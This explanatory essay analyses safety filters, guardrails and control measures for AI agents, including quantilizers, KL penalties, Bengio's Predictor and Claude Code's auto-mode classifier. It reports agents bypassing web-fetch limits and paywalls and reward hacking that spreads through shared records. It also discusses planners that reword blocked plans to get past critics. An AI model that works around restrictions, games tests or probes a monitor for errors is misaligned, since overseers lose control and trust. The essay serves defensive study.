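Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the same bound to design an agent that optimises only up to a point. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks the base policy's actions by score and picks at random from the top share q, weighting each action by how often the base policy would take it. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

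The quantilizer is a filter with a pass rate of q, followed by resampling, so its expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's. Taylor also showed why no other scheme gets a better guarantee for the same amount of selection. If a strategy makes some action r times as likely as it is under the base policy, and all the hidden cost lies in that action, the expected cost rises by a factor of r. The quantilizer never multiplies any action's probability by more than 1/q, and it gets the highest expected score among strategies within that limit.

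Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out how well an agent can do by choosing at random among high-reward options when the reward is badly wrong in a few situations. Suppose an agent can settle in any of 1,000 states, with rewards between 0 and 1, and one state looks excellent but is worth nothing. An agent that maximises the observed reward may settle there. Their quantilising agent explores all the states, then picks at random among those with an observed reward of at least 0.968. They assume that good states are common, which here means that about 32 states are that good. The chance of picking the bad one is then about 3%, so the agent's average true reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94, which is within about 0.06 of the maximum.

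Other kinds of randomness don't give this protection. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a single action leads to a good state and all the others lead to the same corrupt state, which has a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes takes a random one almost always ends up in the corrupt state. Their quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states, so it goes to the good one half the time. This guarantee depends on how good the base distribution is. A quantilizer that drew uniformly from the actions instead of the states would do as badly as the other agents, since nearly all the actions lead to the corrupt state.

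*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be safe, whereas someone who optimises as hard as possible might be choosing from only bad apples. The paper then raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. For a language-model agent, the obvious candidate is the base policy, so it is important to know how safe that policy is.

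### A harmful action that the intent model likes best

Suppose one in 1,000 of the base policy's proposals is a particular harmful action and the rest are harmless. Suppose also that the intent model wrongly gives that action the highest score.

| How the agent uses the intent model | Chance that the harmful action runs | Largest increase the method allows |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that passes half of proposals, stop on a block | 0.1% | None |
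| Filter that passes half of proposals, resample | 0.2% | 2 times |
| Best of 2 | 0.2% | 2 times |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | 1,000 times |
| Filter that passes only the top 1 in 1,000, resample | 100% | 1,000 times |

Best-of-1,000 picks the harmful action whenever it appears among the candidates, which has a probability of 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The strict filter is worse because it rejects everything else, so the planner keeps drawing until the harmful action turns up. Choosing the better of two candidates carries the same risk as a lenient filter that passes half of all candidates. The danger comes from how selective the intent model is, so using it as a filter is no safer if it accepts one proposal in 1,000 and the planner keeps trying.

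Training with a KL penalty fits the same pattern. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the ideal result of such training is the base policy conditioned on an event, much as resampling conditions it on acceptance. The equivalent filter accepts each response with probability e^((score − top score)/λ), where λ is again the strength of the penalty. The 1/p bound still applies when acceptance is random. If scores run from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.1, even the worst response passes about once in 22,000 times, so the overall pass rate is at least that high and the ideal KL-penalised planner can't raise expected harm by more than a factor of 22,000. This guarantee is very weak, and a looser penalty weakens it further.

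Unlike best-of-n, which always has to pick an action, a filter can stop without picking one. If the strict filter in the last row stopped after blocking one action, the harmful action would run only 0.1% of the time. But the agent would be useless, since it would do nothing in the other 99.9% of cases.

### Long runs

A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, and the per-step factors multiply. If the filter passes 99.6% of proposals at each of 1,000 steps and the planner resamples after every block, the bound on the cost of the whole run is (1/0.996)^1000, or about 55, times the base policy's expected cost. With a 99% pass rate, the multiplier is over 23,000.

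Most filters will not come near the bound. If each action does separate damage and doesn't affect later steps, a pass rate of 99.6% raises total damage by at most 0.4%. A filter can reach the full factor of 55 when it keeps removing the same safeguard. Suppose that at each step the base policy has a 0.4% chance of pausing to ask the user whether to continue, that one question is enough to prevent harm, and that the filter always rejects the question as unhelpful. The filter then raises the share of runs that get through 1,000 steps without a question from 1.8% to 100%, a factor of 55.

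Stopping at the first block keeps the original guarantee, but at the same pass rate, 98% of runs would end before step 1,000. Developers of long-running agents therefore have a strong reason to let the planner try again, even though the bound then weakens with every step.

### When the base policy is itself a learned imitation

The bound compares an agent with its base policy, so it is reassuring only if the base policy rarely does harm. It also assumes that the base policy stays fixed. If a planner learns from being blocked, as the Road Runner agent did, its distribution of proposals changes, and the new distribution's level of harm is unknown.

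Many current agents fail the first condition for at least some rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested language-model agents without guardrails on three benchmarks, some of which included adversarial tasks. Between 20% and 78% of runs broke rules that ordinary code could have enforced. If a base policy does harm in 20% of cases, a bound that allows twice as much harm guarantees very little.

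*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why an agent can be unsafe even when it is kept close to a model trained to imitate careful people. Suppose careful engineers never wipe a shared repository, but a model trained on their work gives that action a probability of one in 1,000. The model can still score well as an imitation, because the usual measure mainly penalises it for giving low probability to things the engineers do. An agent identical to the model has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the engineers, because the agent sometimes wipes the repository and they never do.

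Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable theory of how the demonstrators behave, giving shorter theories more weight. For each theory, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. This second theory is only slightly longer and fits all data from before the event equally well, so the imitator must keep some probability on it. A planner can therefore wait for the event and then switch to near-optimal reward-seeking. However safe the demonstrators were, the resulting KL divergence from the imitator depends on the extra length of the second theory. More training data helps only by making the simplest unprecedented event more complex, which happens extremely slowly.

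Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a chat and rewarded it when the student's replies had positive sentiment. The base policy and the student were both Mixtral, an open language model. They capped the agent's KL divergence from the base policy at 10 or 20 nats over a whole episode. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the agents learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Most of the divergence came at the start. Once the transcript contained a few silent turns, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence.

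A budget of 10 nats corresponds to selecting about one episode in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that share of real conversations has a teacher who stays silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the base policy above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. Longer chats with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty turns, so they advise developers to count total divergence instead of divergence per token. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theorem, since being optimal was not what made silence simple, but it shows that a planner can use up a modest budget on behaviour that an imitator merely fails to rule out.

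A lenient filter applies much less pressure than this. One check with a pass rate of one half uses 0.69 nats, and the run with 1,000 checks at 99.6% uses 4. The 1/p bound also still holds despite Cohen and colleagues' argument, because it is relative to the learned base policy and not to the people it was learned from. In practice, this means measuring how often the base policy itself does harm, which takes many trials. After 3,000 independent runs with no harm, a developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000.

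Cohen and colleagues also describe a safer base policy called a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible theories about the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the theories give an action 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator requests help from a person. As long as the true theory is in the set, any agent within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the real demonstrators. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

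### Guardrails that act on the worst plausible theory

A filter can apply the same pessimism to harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of theories of the world, one of which is correct. Averaging the theories' estimates of an action's risk can understate that risk if most of them disagree with the correct one. Using the highest estimate guarantees that the true risk is no larger, but it lets a single implausible theory block every action. Their guardrail therefore uses the highest estimate among theories that remain plausible given the data.

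In this invented example, an agent plans to delete some branches on a project's server, and three theories fit the information it has about the server.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that deletion does harm |
|---|---|---|
| The server branches are only backups | 90% | 0.1% |
| Colleagues use them occasionally | 8% | 3% |
| Colleagues keep unfinished work there | 2% | 90% |

The weighted average risk is 2.1%, so a filter with a 5% threshold would allow the deletion. A filter that uses the highest risk under any of the three theories, 90%, would block it.

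The guardrail uses a parameter, α, to choose which theories to consider. It ranks them from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three theories. With α = 0.05, it drops the third, so the highest remaining risk is 3% and the deletion goes ahead.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true risk, at any time or in any context. This holds even if the data come from a changing process, such as an agent that learns as it acts, but the true theory must be among the candidates. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α must be below about one in 20,000, so the guardrail has to consider very unlikely theories. They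 also prove a version for independent observations from a fixed source, which needs no α but holds only after some unspecified amount of data.

The experiment tested both guardrails on a toy agent choosing among ten actions with uncertain rewards, in a game that "exploded" if the reward went above a threshold. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended harmlessly if the guardrail rejected every action. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed much like a filter that averages over the theories, sometimes with both less reward and more explosions. The theorem holds, but in this experiment the guardrail prevented explosions mostly by being extremely cautious.

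Even a guardrail that was given the true theory in the experiment often let the agent die when the threshold was 10%. An agent that takes a 10% risk of exploding at every step has a 93% chance of exploding within 25 steps, so a per-action threshold has to account for the number of actions the agent will take.

The pessimistic approach has an advantage when the evidence about harm is unreliable. The theories "this event is harm" and "this event is harm that somebody records" fit the data equally well as long as the records are correct, so a sufficiently small α keeps both. If tampering with the records is harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt without any earlier example of tampering. For an intent model, the records might be users' complaints, and tampering might mean hiding a deletion so that nobody complains.

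Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, including limiting overcaution, computing the probabilities for realistic theories, and making sure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

### The Scientist AI guardrail

Yoshua Bengio now leads research at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that wants to build such an estimator as a general-purpose model called Scientist AI. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models. The design addresses the concern, not covered by the 1/p bound, that a very capable filter might have goals of its own and approve harmful actions on purpose.

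*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of the argument. Its design centres on a Predictor that estimates the probability that statements are true. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X", so that the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training also never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions. The developers can train it to predict that an action would cause harm, but they can't select a version of it on the basis that its answers led to good outcomes.

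As a guardrail, the Predictor estimates the chance of a specified harm both if the system releases an output and if it abstains. The guardrail withholds the output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would block an output that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 3% but allow one that raises it from 40% to 42%. Both add two percentage points of risk, but the first raises the log-odds by 1.12 and the second by only 0.08.

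The central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose outputs would raise the log-odds of harm too far even with the guardrail in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The paper groups Predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. These arguments are about a design, since the paper gives requirements for preparing the training data but no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*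 (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them.

The theorem offers little protection against an ordinary mistake about what a user wants, because it covers harms that need many coordinated errors, whereas a single wrong approval can delete a colleague's branch. The paper excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, adversarial inputs and the safety of agents built around the Predictor. It also measures safety against the best conclusions one could draw from the available data, and that data might not reveal the hazard.

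The paper makes a good case for the filter role in general. The guardrail's developers have to define "harm" in words, and Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They say their own definition can be imperfect because only the guardrail uses it, and nothing in the Predictor's training maximises it. That reasoning works for the Predictor, but it doesn't cover an agent that searches for actions the guardrail's definition fails to exclude.

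### What a filter cannot do

A filter can't supply a good plan that the base policy never proposes. The 1/p factor limits benefits as well as harms. If the base policy proposes the right plan once in 10,000 attempts, a filter needs a pass rate of around one in 10,000 to make that plan the usual choice, and such a filter could also multiply harm by 10,000. For this reason, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) questions whether limiting optimisation is worthwhile, on the grounds that restricting all of an agent's planning, including the harmless parts, is likely to reduce performance significantly. The loss should be smaller for planners that are already good, since Gao and colleagues found that a larger planner gained less from optimisation.

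A filter that checks one action at a time also misses omissions. Suppose the agent deletes only local branches, as the user wanted, but doesn't mention that one of them held the only copy of unfinished work. Each command may be acceptable, and the filter can't catch the missing warning because it checks only the actions the agent proposes. A filter that checks the whole plan has a better chance of catching the omission if the intent model predicts that the user would want a warning.

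Stopping an agent can also cause harm. An agent that is moving a database may have deleted the old copy before the filter blocks the step that completes the new one. If the filter blocks a fraction 1 − p of proposals and each stop causes harm s, it adds (1 − p) × s to the expected harm per proposal, and it is worth having only if it prevents more than that. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 would cause 100 units of harm, and the filter blocks 2% of proposals, including all the harmful ones. It prevents an average of 0.1 units of harm per proposal. If each stop causes half a unit of harm, the filter adds only 0.01 units per proposal, but if each stop causes 10 units, it adds 0.2 and does more harm than good.

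For some policies, no computable filter can be perfect. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite text, a computable guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, a computable guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof doesn't establish how often a real filter will make mistakes.

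Developers don't need a learned filter for rules that are easy to decide, and many useful rules are. The guardrails in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* were ordinary code, and they made violations of the enforceable rules impossible with no measured loss of usefulness. In the branch case, code could enforce "never delete a remote branch without confirmation", but a learned model still has to judge whether "clean up old branches" was meant to include the server.

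## Planners that search for whatever the critic accepts

The guarantees for a filter assume that the planner draws again from the same base policy after a block. A language-model agent rarely does this, because it reads the refusal and adjusts its next proposal. The intent model's verdicts then start to guide the search.

The planner proposes remote deletion one time in ten, and the filter misses 20% of these proposals. When the planner drew a new plan after every block, remote deletion made up 2.4% of the actions that ran. If it instead keeps its plan and rewords it after each block, and every rewording has the same 20% chance of passing, the deletion goes through in 4.9% of runs with three attempts. With unlimited attempts, it goes through in all 10% of the runs that started with it, so the filter only delays it.

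The filter is the same in both cases, but the second planner searches the plans that the intent model accepts for the one that does most for the task. Any harmful plan that the model wrongly accepts is a candidate, however rare it was under the base policy. If the planner optimises only for acceptance, the filter becomes its objective, with only two possible scores. Training against the verdicts can build this behaviour into the planner's weights, but a planner with fixed weights can also search this way within a single task.

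The danger therefore depends heavily on the planner's goal. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that an AI system is more likely to exploit a helper model if the helper supplies its training signal, or if the system understands its own situation. The danger is smaller when the system's goal hardly depends on the helper's output. The danger also depends on the system's ability, including how much computing power it has to develop an exploit.

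### The nearest unblocked strategy

According to a well-known argument, if a developer forbids a searching planner's best plan for reaching a goal, the next-best is often a similar plan that the rule doesn't cover. That plan will probably do similar harm because it works for similar reasons. When the developer forbids it too, the search moves on to another. The Road Runner agent went through one round of this when it found a new place to wait for the Coyote.

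The argument applies when the planner picks plans for their consequences, the domain is too complex for anyone to list every plan similar to a bad one, and the planner has no exact specification of what the developer values. A ban on playing in the centre at noughts and crosses has no loophole, because anyone can check all nine squares. Chess is far too complex for that, but a chess program has an exact test for checkmate, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of winning.

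A simple phrase can describe a set that is very hard to specify. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of poisonous molecules is extremely irregular, and a ban on one poison leaves the others. "Branches that somebody still needs" is a similar phrase. An agent forbidden to delete remote branches might instead change a server setting so that inactive branches expire. The usual remedy is to confine the planner to a conservative set of approved strategies, such as deleting local branches that are already merged, instead of allowing everything that isn't banned. However, this also rules out good plans that nobody thought to approve.

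Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested learning the restriction instead. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue one, and the owner adds another rule. Armstrong proposed giving the robot these rules as examples and having it infer what they have in common. He hoped that a varied enough set, including rules against vacuuming the cat and using bleach on paintings, might even lead an AI to infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He left open whether this would work, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate people instead.

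One commenter thought it might, because neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their data, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that the simplest rule can be the wrong one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, "get people to press the button" may explain the data more simply than a rule about vases. Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with his post, but didn't say which part.

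Intent models built on language models already have much of the generalisation that Armstrong wanted. For example, they can treat blue vases like white ones without explicit instruction. This removes the most absurd loopholes, but the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument still applies if the planner can reach even one error, and a learned boundary has errors in places that are hard to predict.

Agents do look for ways around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the company's cases into four categories, two of which closely match this behavior. In one, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. In the other, it bypassed limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some cases in the report involved US government agency websites, and Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

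These are selected cases, so they can't show how often agents look for workarounds, and the restrictions were not learned models of intent. They do suggest that an agent may look for a workaround just to complete an ordinary task, without any wish to fool a critic. In a September 2026 assessment of more serious incidents during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic found that the models never strayed from trying to solve the exercises they were given, sometimes tried to stop the task, and never tried to conceal evidence of their actions.

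Anthropic's response to the October cases was closer to confinement than to another patch, because it cut off live web access for internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

### Grader optimisation

A planner can also have a much more direct reason to look for a critic's mistakes. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against what he called grader optimisation, which means designing AI systems in which an "actor" proposes plans and is motivated to get high marks from a "grader".

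Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. She could give him those values directly, or she could make him care only about plans that she would rate as hard-working and well-behaved. At first, both versions of the boy act alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and without noticing it she rates a plan slightly higher if it involves time near the gym. The boy who cares about her ratings starts to favour plans that take him near the gym. As he gets cleverer, he finds bigger flaws in her judgement, and eventually he prefers plans with absurdly high ratings that have nothing to do with school. The boy who values hard work and good behaviour might stumble on one of these plans, but he has no reason to search for them.

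Searching for whatever the grader accepts is worse than choosing the best of many random candidates. Best-of-n finds overrated plans by chance, while a capable grader-optimiser can study the grader to find its errors. Turner also objected that such a system works against itself, because one part tries to trick the grader while another tries not to be tricked. Adding more graders does not remove that conflict. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident that this would hold even if the grader were reasonably smarter than the actor.

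The argument applies to approval-directed agents such as Christiano's Arthur, at least when their possible actions are as varied as paragraphs of English. Turner expected the problem to be mild when an agent has only a few possible actions. The argument doesn't cover using a grader to give rewards during training, which changes the actor without necessarily making high ratings its goal, or someone who thinks of five ways to spend the afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun.

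So a planner that tries to do the user's task while a critic checks its work is not a grader-optimiser, but it becomes one if its aim shifts to getting past the critic. Turner also advised against any scheme that depends on adequately judging every plan an AI can come up with, and a filter used as the only safeguard would be such a scheme.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted that a planner which searches widely for the highest-rated plan will find overrated ones, but he disagreed that the alternative is safer. Suppose developers want an AI that values making diamonds. During training, it puts a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, and they reward it because they can't tell the difference. The AI may then come to value pictures of diamonds, and it will pursue them with all its ability. To instil the right value, the developers would have needed to catch the trick, so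 they still face the problem of a fallible evaluator during training.

Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. People love their mothers without having an exact definition of love, and slightly wrong values can still lead to good behaviour because the agent isn't searching for the cases where they go wrong. Shah thought this underrated the danger, since the wrong values direct such an agent's search. He imagined an AI that sincerely wants diamonds and runs so many factories that even a 0.001% gain in efficiency is large. It considers a cheaper process that adds some impurities. The more such savings it looks for, the more often it has to decide what still counts as a diamond, and its concept of a diamond may eventually fail.

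Turner also observed that he usually considers three plans at most, which is nothing like searching through every possible plan. Shah replied that a short list isn't safe in itself, because something chose the two or three plans on it. Turner agreed that most of the work is in generating plans. The same concern applies to the base policy that proposes plans to a filter. If a planner internally discards a thousand ideas and submits one, the filter receives a single proposal that may already be the result of heavy selection.

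Shah also expected that a good critic could read the reasoning behind a plan, not just the plan. The critic wouldn't have to be free of errors, as long as the planner it was checking couldn't exploit them.

Wei Dai raised a different worry, that an AI which declines to search for the best plan will lose out to one that does. Turner thought the opposite, because an agent that searches every possible plan has to spend effort protecting its judgement from the tricks it finds, and it could save that effort by not searching where such tricks lie. Dai doubted that avoiding them is so easy, since people search only a little and still talk themselves into cults and crazy ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might need to search as much as a society does, and could come across just as many dangerous ideas. Turner raised his estimate of how common such ideas are but did not think this affected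 his point about graders.

Dai offered charitable funding as a counterexample. Grant-makers read many proposals, including some tailored to exploit them, yet nobody concludes that grant-making is doomed, and funders try to make their evaluation harder to exploit. Turner replied that funders can't choose who applies, whereas someone designing a system from scratch can leave exploitative applicants out.

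The exchange did not refute Turner's central point that a planner aiming for a high rating has a reason to find the critic's errors, while one aiming to do the task does not. Shah's point about short lists also still holds. Nobody showed whether the errors in an AI's instilled values would be smaller than the errors it could find in a critic, and Turner said he didn't know how to instil values perfectly. The discussion also didn't settle Dai's question about how much searching a very capable AI would need.

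### When the planner is more capable than the critic

A critic can fail without deception if the planner understands something the critic doesn't. Paul Christiano debated this in December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. Alfour imagined a supervisor, made up of people and an AI, that can judge a plan's effects up to a day ahead. The planner learns to avoid plans that turn out badly within a day. It then learns to plan years ahead, and the supervisor approves a plan that would be disastrous on that timescale.

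Christiano asked how the planner had learned to plan years ahead without carrying out such plans. He argued that the supervisor could improve in the same way, whatever the answer. In the simple design they discussed, the planner and the supervisor are two outputs of one neural network, and both receive the same data, including the results of any tool the planner uses. Training rewards the planner for plans that people, with the supervisor's help, judge to be good, and rewards the supervisor for accurate answers to questions such as "what will happen to the temperature if we turn this machine on?" If the network already contains a belief about that, the supervisor can score well by reporting it, so training should settle on another strategy only if that strategy scores better.

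Alfour then suggested that the planner might become part of a larger system of tools and other programs, and that the planner's own beliefs would no longer explain how that system behaves. Christiano answered that the supervisor judges each step towards such a system before the planner takes it, and that anyone who always places the danger in the next system still has to say where the real difficulty begins. He agreed that one model with even a simple workspace can do kinds of thinking that don't happen inside the model alone. He also acknowledged a gap in his proposal, since the planner may understand a consequence implicitly while the supervisor fails to use that knowledge in its answers. His research was aimed at those cases.

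His argument is a good reply to the claim that planners must outgrow their critics, but it assumes the critic has the same information as the planner. The *ToolFence* judge receives only the user's request, one proposed call and some labels. A coding agent that has spent an hour reading a repository may have found that a release script depends on an old branch. A judge without that context can't work this out, however intelligent it is. Giving the critic more of the record would help in such cases, but not when the critic already has the relevant facts and can't follow their consequences.

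### What retries are worth

Suppose a filter lets through 17% of overeager actions, the rate that Anthropic measured for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. If a planner keeps attempting the same unauthorised thing, and each attempt has an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is

1 − 0.83^k

If each attempt independently has a 17% chance of success, at least one of three attempts succeeds about 43% of the time, and with four attempts a success is more likely than not. Real attempts are not independent, so this table compares independent attempts with three invented alternatives that start from the same 17%.

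| How the attempts are related | One attempt | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner resubmits the same action and always gets the same verdict | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Half of the plans pass 2% of the time and half pass 32% of the time | 17% | 37% | 48% |
| Every attempt is independent | 17% | 43% | 61% |
| The planner learns from each block, and its chance of passing rises by ten percentage points | 17% | 62% | 91% |

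If a critic blocks a plan because it has identified the flaw, it will probably block a reworded version too, which makes retries less useful to the planner than the formula suggests. Explanations can make retries more useful if the planner uses them to find wording that passes. The critic might also become stricter after blocking earlier attempts. All four rows describe a planner that persists with the harmful plan. A planner that responds to a block by asking the user or proposing a local clean-up does not pose this risk, however many attempts it gets.

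If the base policy is fixed, limiting a planner to k attempts keeps expected harm to at most k times that of a single attempt. That bound fails once the planner adapts, because a planner that proposes something harmful in one of 1,000 first attempts might do so half the time after a block. Even then, the chance of harm is at most the sum of the chances at each attempt. A developer who allows three attempts can therefore test what the planner proposes at first, after one block and after two, whereas unlimited retries would require testing an unlimited number of situations.

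Strict limits also stop harmless work. If a task has 200 harmless actions and a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of such actions at random, a rule that ends the task at the first block would end 63% of such tasks early. A rule that waits for the third block would end only 8%, but it would give a persistent planner three attempts to get past the filter instead of one.

Repeated blocks also make it more likely that the plan is harmful. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and the same filter blocks 83% of harmful ones, a single block means a 14% chance that the proposal was harmful. If the filter also blocks a reworded version of the plan, and its errors are independent, the chance rises to about 97%. The real figure would be lower, since a critic that wrongly blocked a harmless plan once may do so again, but it is still sensible to call in a person after a second block.

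When the possible harm is serious enough, even one attempt may be unacceptable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to aggressively probe or escape a testing environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A false alarm there does little more than interrupt a test.

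### Rejected attempts as examples

Limiting one agent's retries doesn't restrict other agents that can see its attempts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems in which one visible test expects a wrong answer, so every correct solution fails it. The instructions forbid writing code that caters to particular tests, and tell agents to stop and explain if they can't complete the task properly. An agent cheats if it makes the faulty test pass anyway. In most of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with each submission labeled as accepted or rejected.

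In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and labeled them, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw those cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents (34%) also cheated. The right baseline for comparison is uncertain. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated in Vaid's first experiment, but in another, 44% of lone agents did so after reading a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

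The reviewer and the agents were the same model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. It recognised almost every cheat as a reviewer, which gives some support to Christiano's view that a critic can keep up with a planner of equal ability, at least when the rule is explicit and the violation is visible in the code. However, the model still cheated often as a planner, despite being able to recognise violations.

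If the same reviewer had judged the second group's work with the same accuracy, about 0.2% of those agents would have got a cheat accepted, so the filter would still work. But with a filter that misses 17% of cheats, about 5.8% of the agents would have got one accepted, compared with 1.2% if only 7% had tried. The rejected examples change the distribution of proposals, and the 1/p bound holds only if that distribution stays fixed.

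Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and this fell to 68% with an extra line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Agents may also get a method from the record, since every honest solution fails the faulty test and the cheat is working code that passes it. Rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the method and could run the visible tests to check that it worked.

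Explaining the problem reduced cheating more than a label did, if the explanation came early. When the record had no labels, an honest agent's chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after such a warning when the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did when the system had already accepted it. Warnings also reduced cheating in networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels. By the fourth round after the cheat appeared, 12% of agents were cheating when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% without warnings.

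The choice of planner mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All of the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. Agents may be less willing to copy a teammate who deletes somebody's work than one who uses a trick to pass a test.

Vaid leaves to future research whether removing a rejected cheat from the shared record would stop other agents from copying it. The same question arises for a single agent that retries with its blocked plan still in its context. Removing the plan might make the next proposal less like it, but the agent would also lose its record of what the filter refused.

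## Classifiers that allow or block each action

Coding agents have traditionally asked users for permission before running most commands. Claude Code users approved 93% of these requests when Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Rates that high suggest that many users approve requests without reading them, and others turn the requests off. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with a classifier. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the starting mode for terminal sessions in current versions of Claude Code.

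### One command's path through auto mode

If the agent in the branch example proposes a command that deletes every matching branch from the server, Claude Code applies fixed rules before it runs the classifier. A user or company can forbid a command or require Claude Code to ask the user before running it. Tools that only read or search files run immediately. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control. Users can also approve commands in advance, such as the one that runs a project's tests. Auto mode keeps narrow approvals like that but suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let almost any action skip the classifier.

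None of these rules settles the deletion, so it goes to the classifier, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The first stage answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If it allows the command, the command runs. Otherwise, a second stage gets the same input with an instruction to reason before deciding. It compares the command with a list of block rules, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the user asked for. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reproduces some of the rules that shipped in March, including a block on deleting remote branches. The user's request, "Clean up old branches", doesn't mention the server, so the second stage should block the command.

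The agent then receives the denial, the reason for it, and an instruction to find a safer way to do the task without working around the block. It might delete only the merged local branches, or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user, because each further attempt is another chance to get past the classifier. If no user is present, Claude Code ends the process. The reasons give the agent a little of the feedback a critic would, but the classifier judges each action rather than the plan behind it.

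### Related to the goal or authorised by the user

The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised an action, not just whether the action is related to the request. Deleting stale remote branches, for example, is plainly related to a request to clean up old branches, but the user may not have authorised it. Under the classifier's prompt, anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

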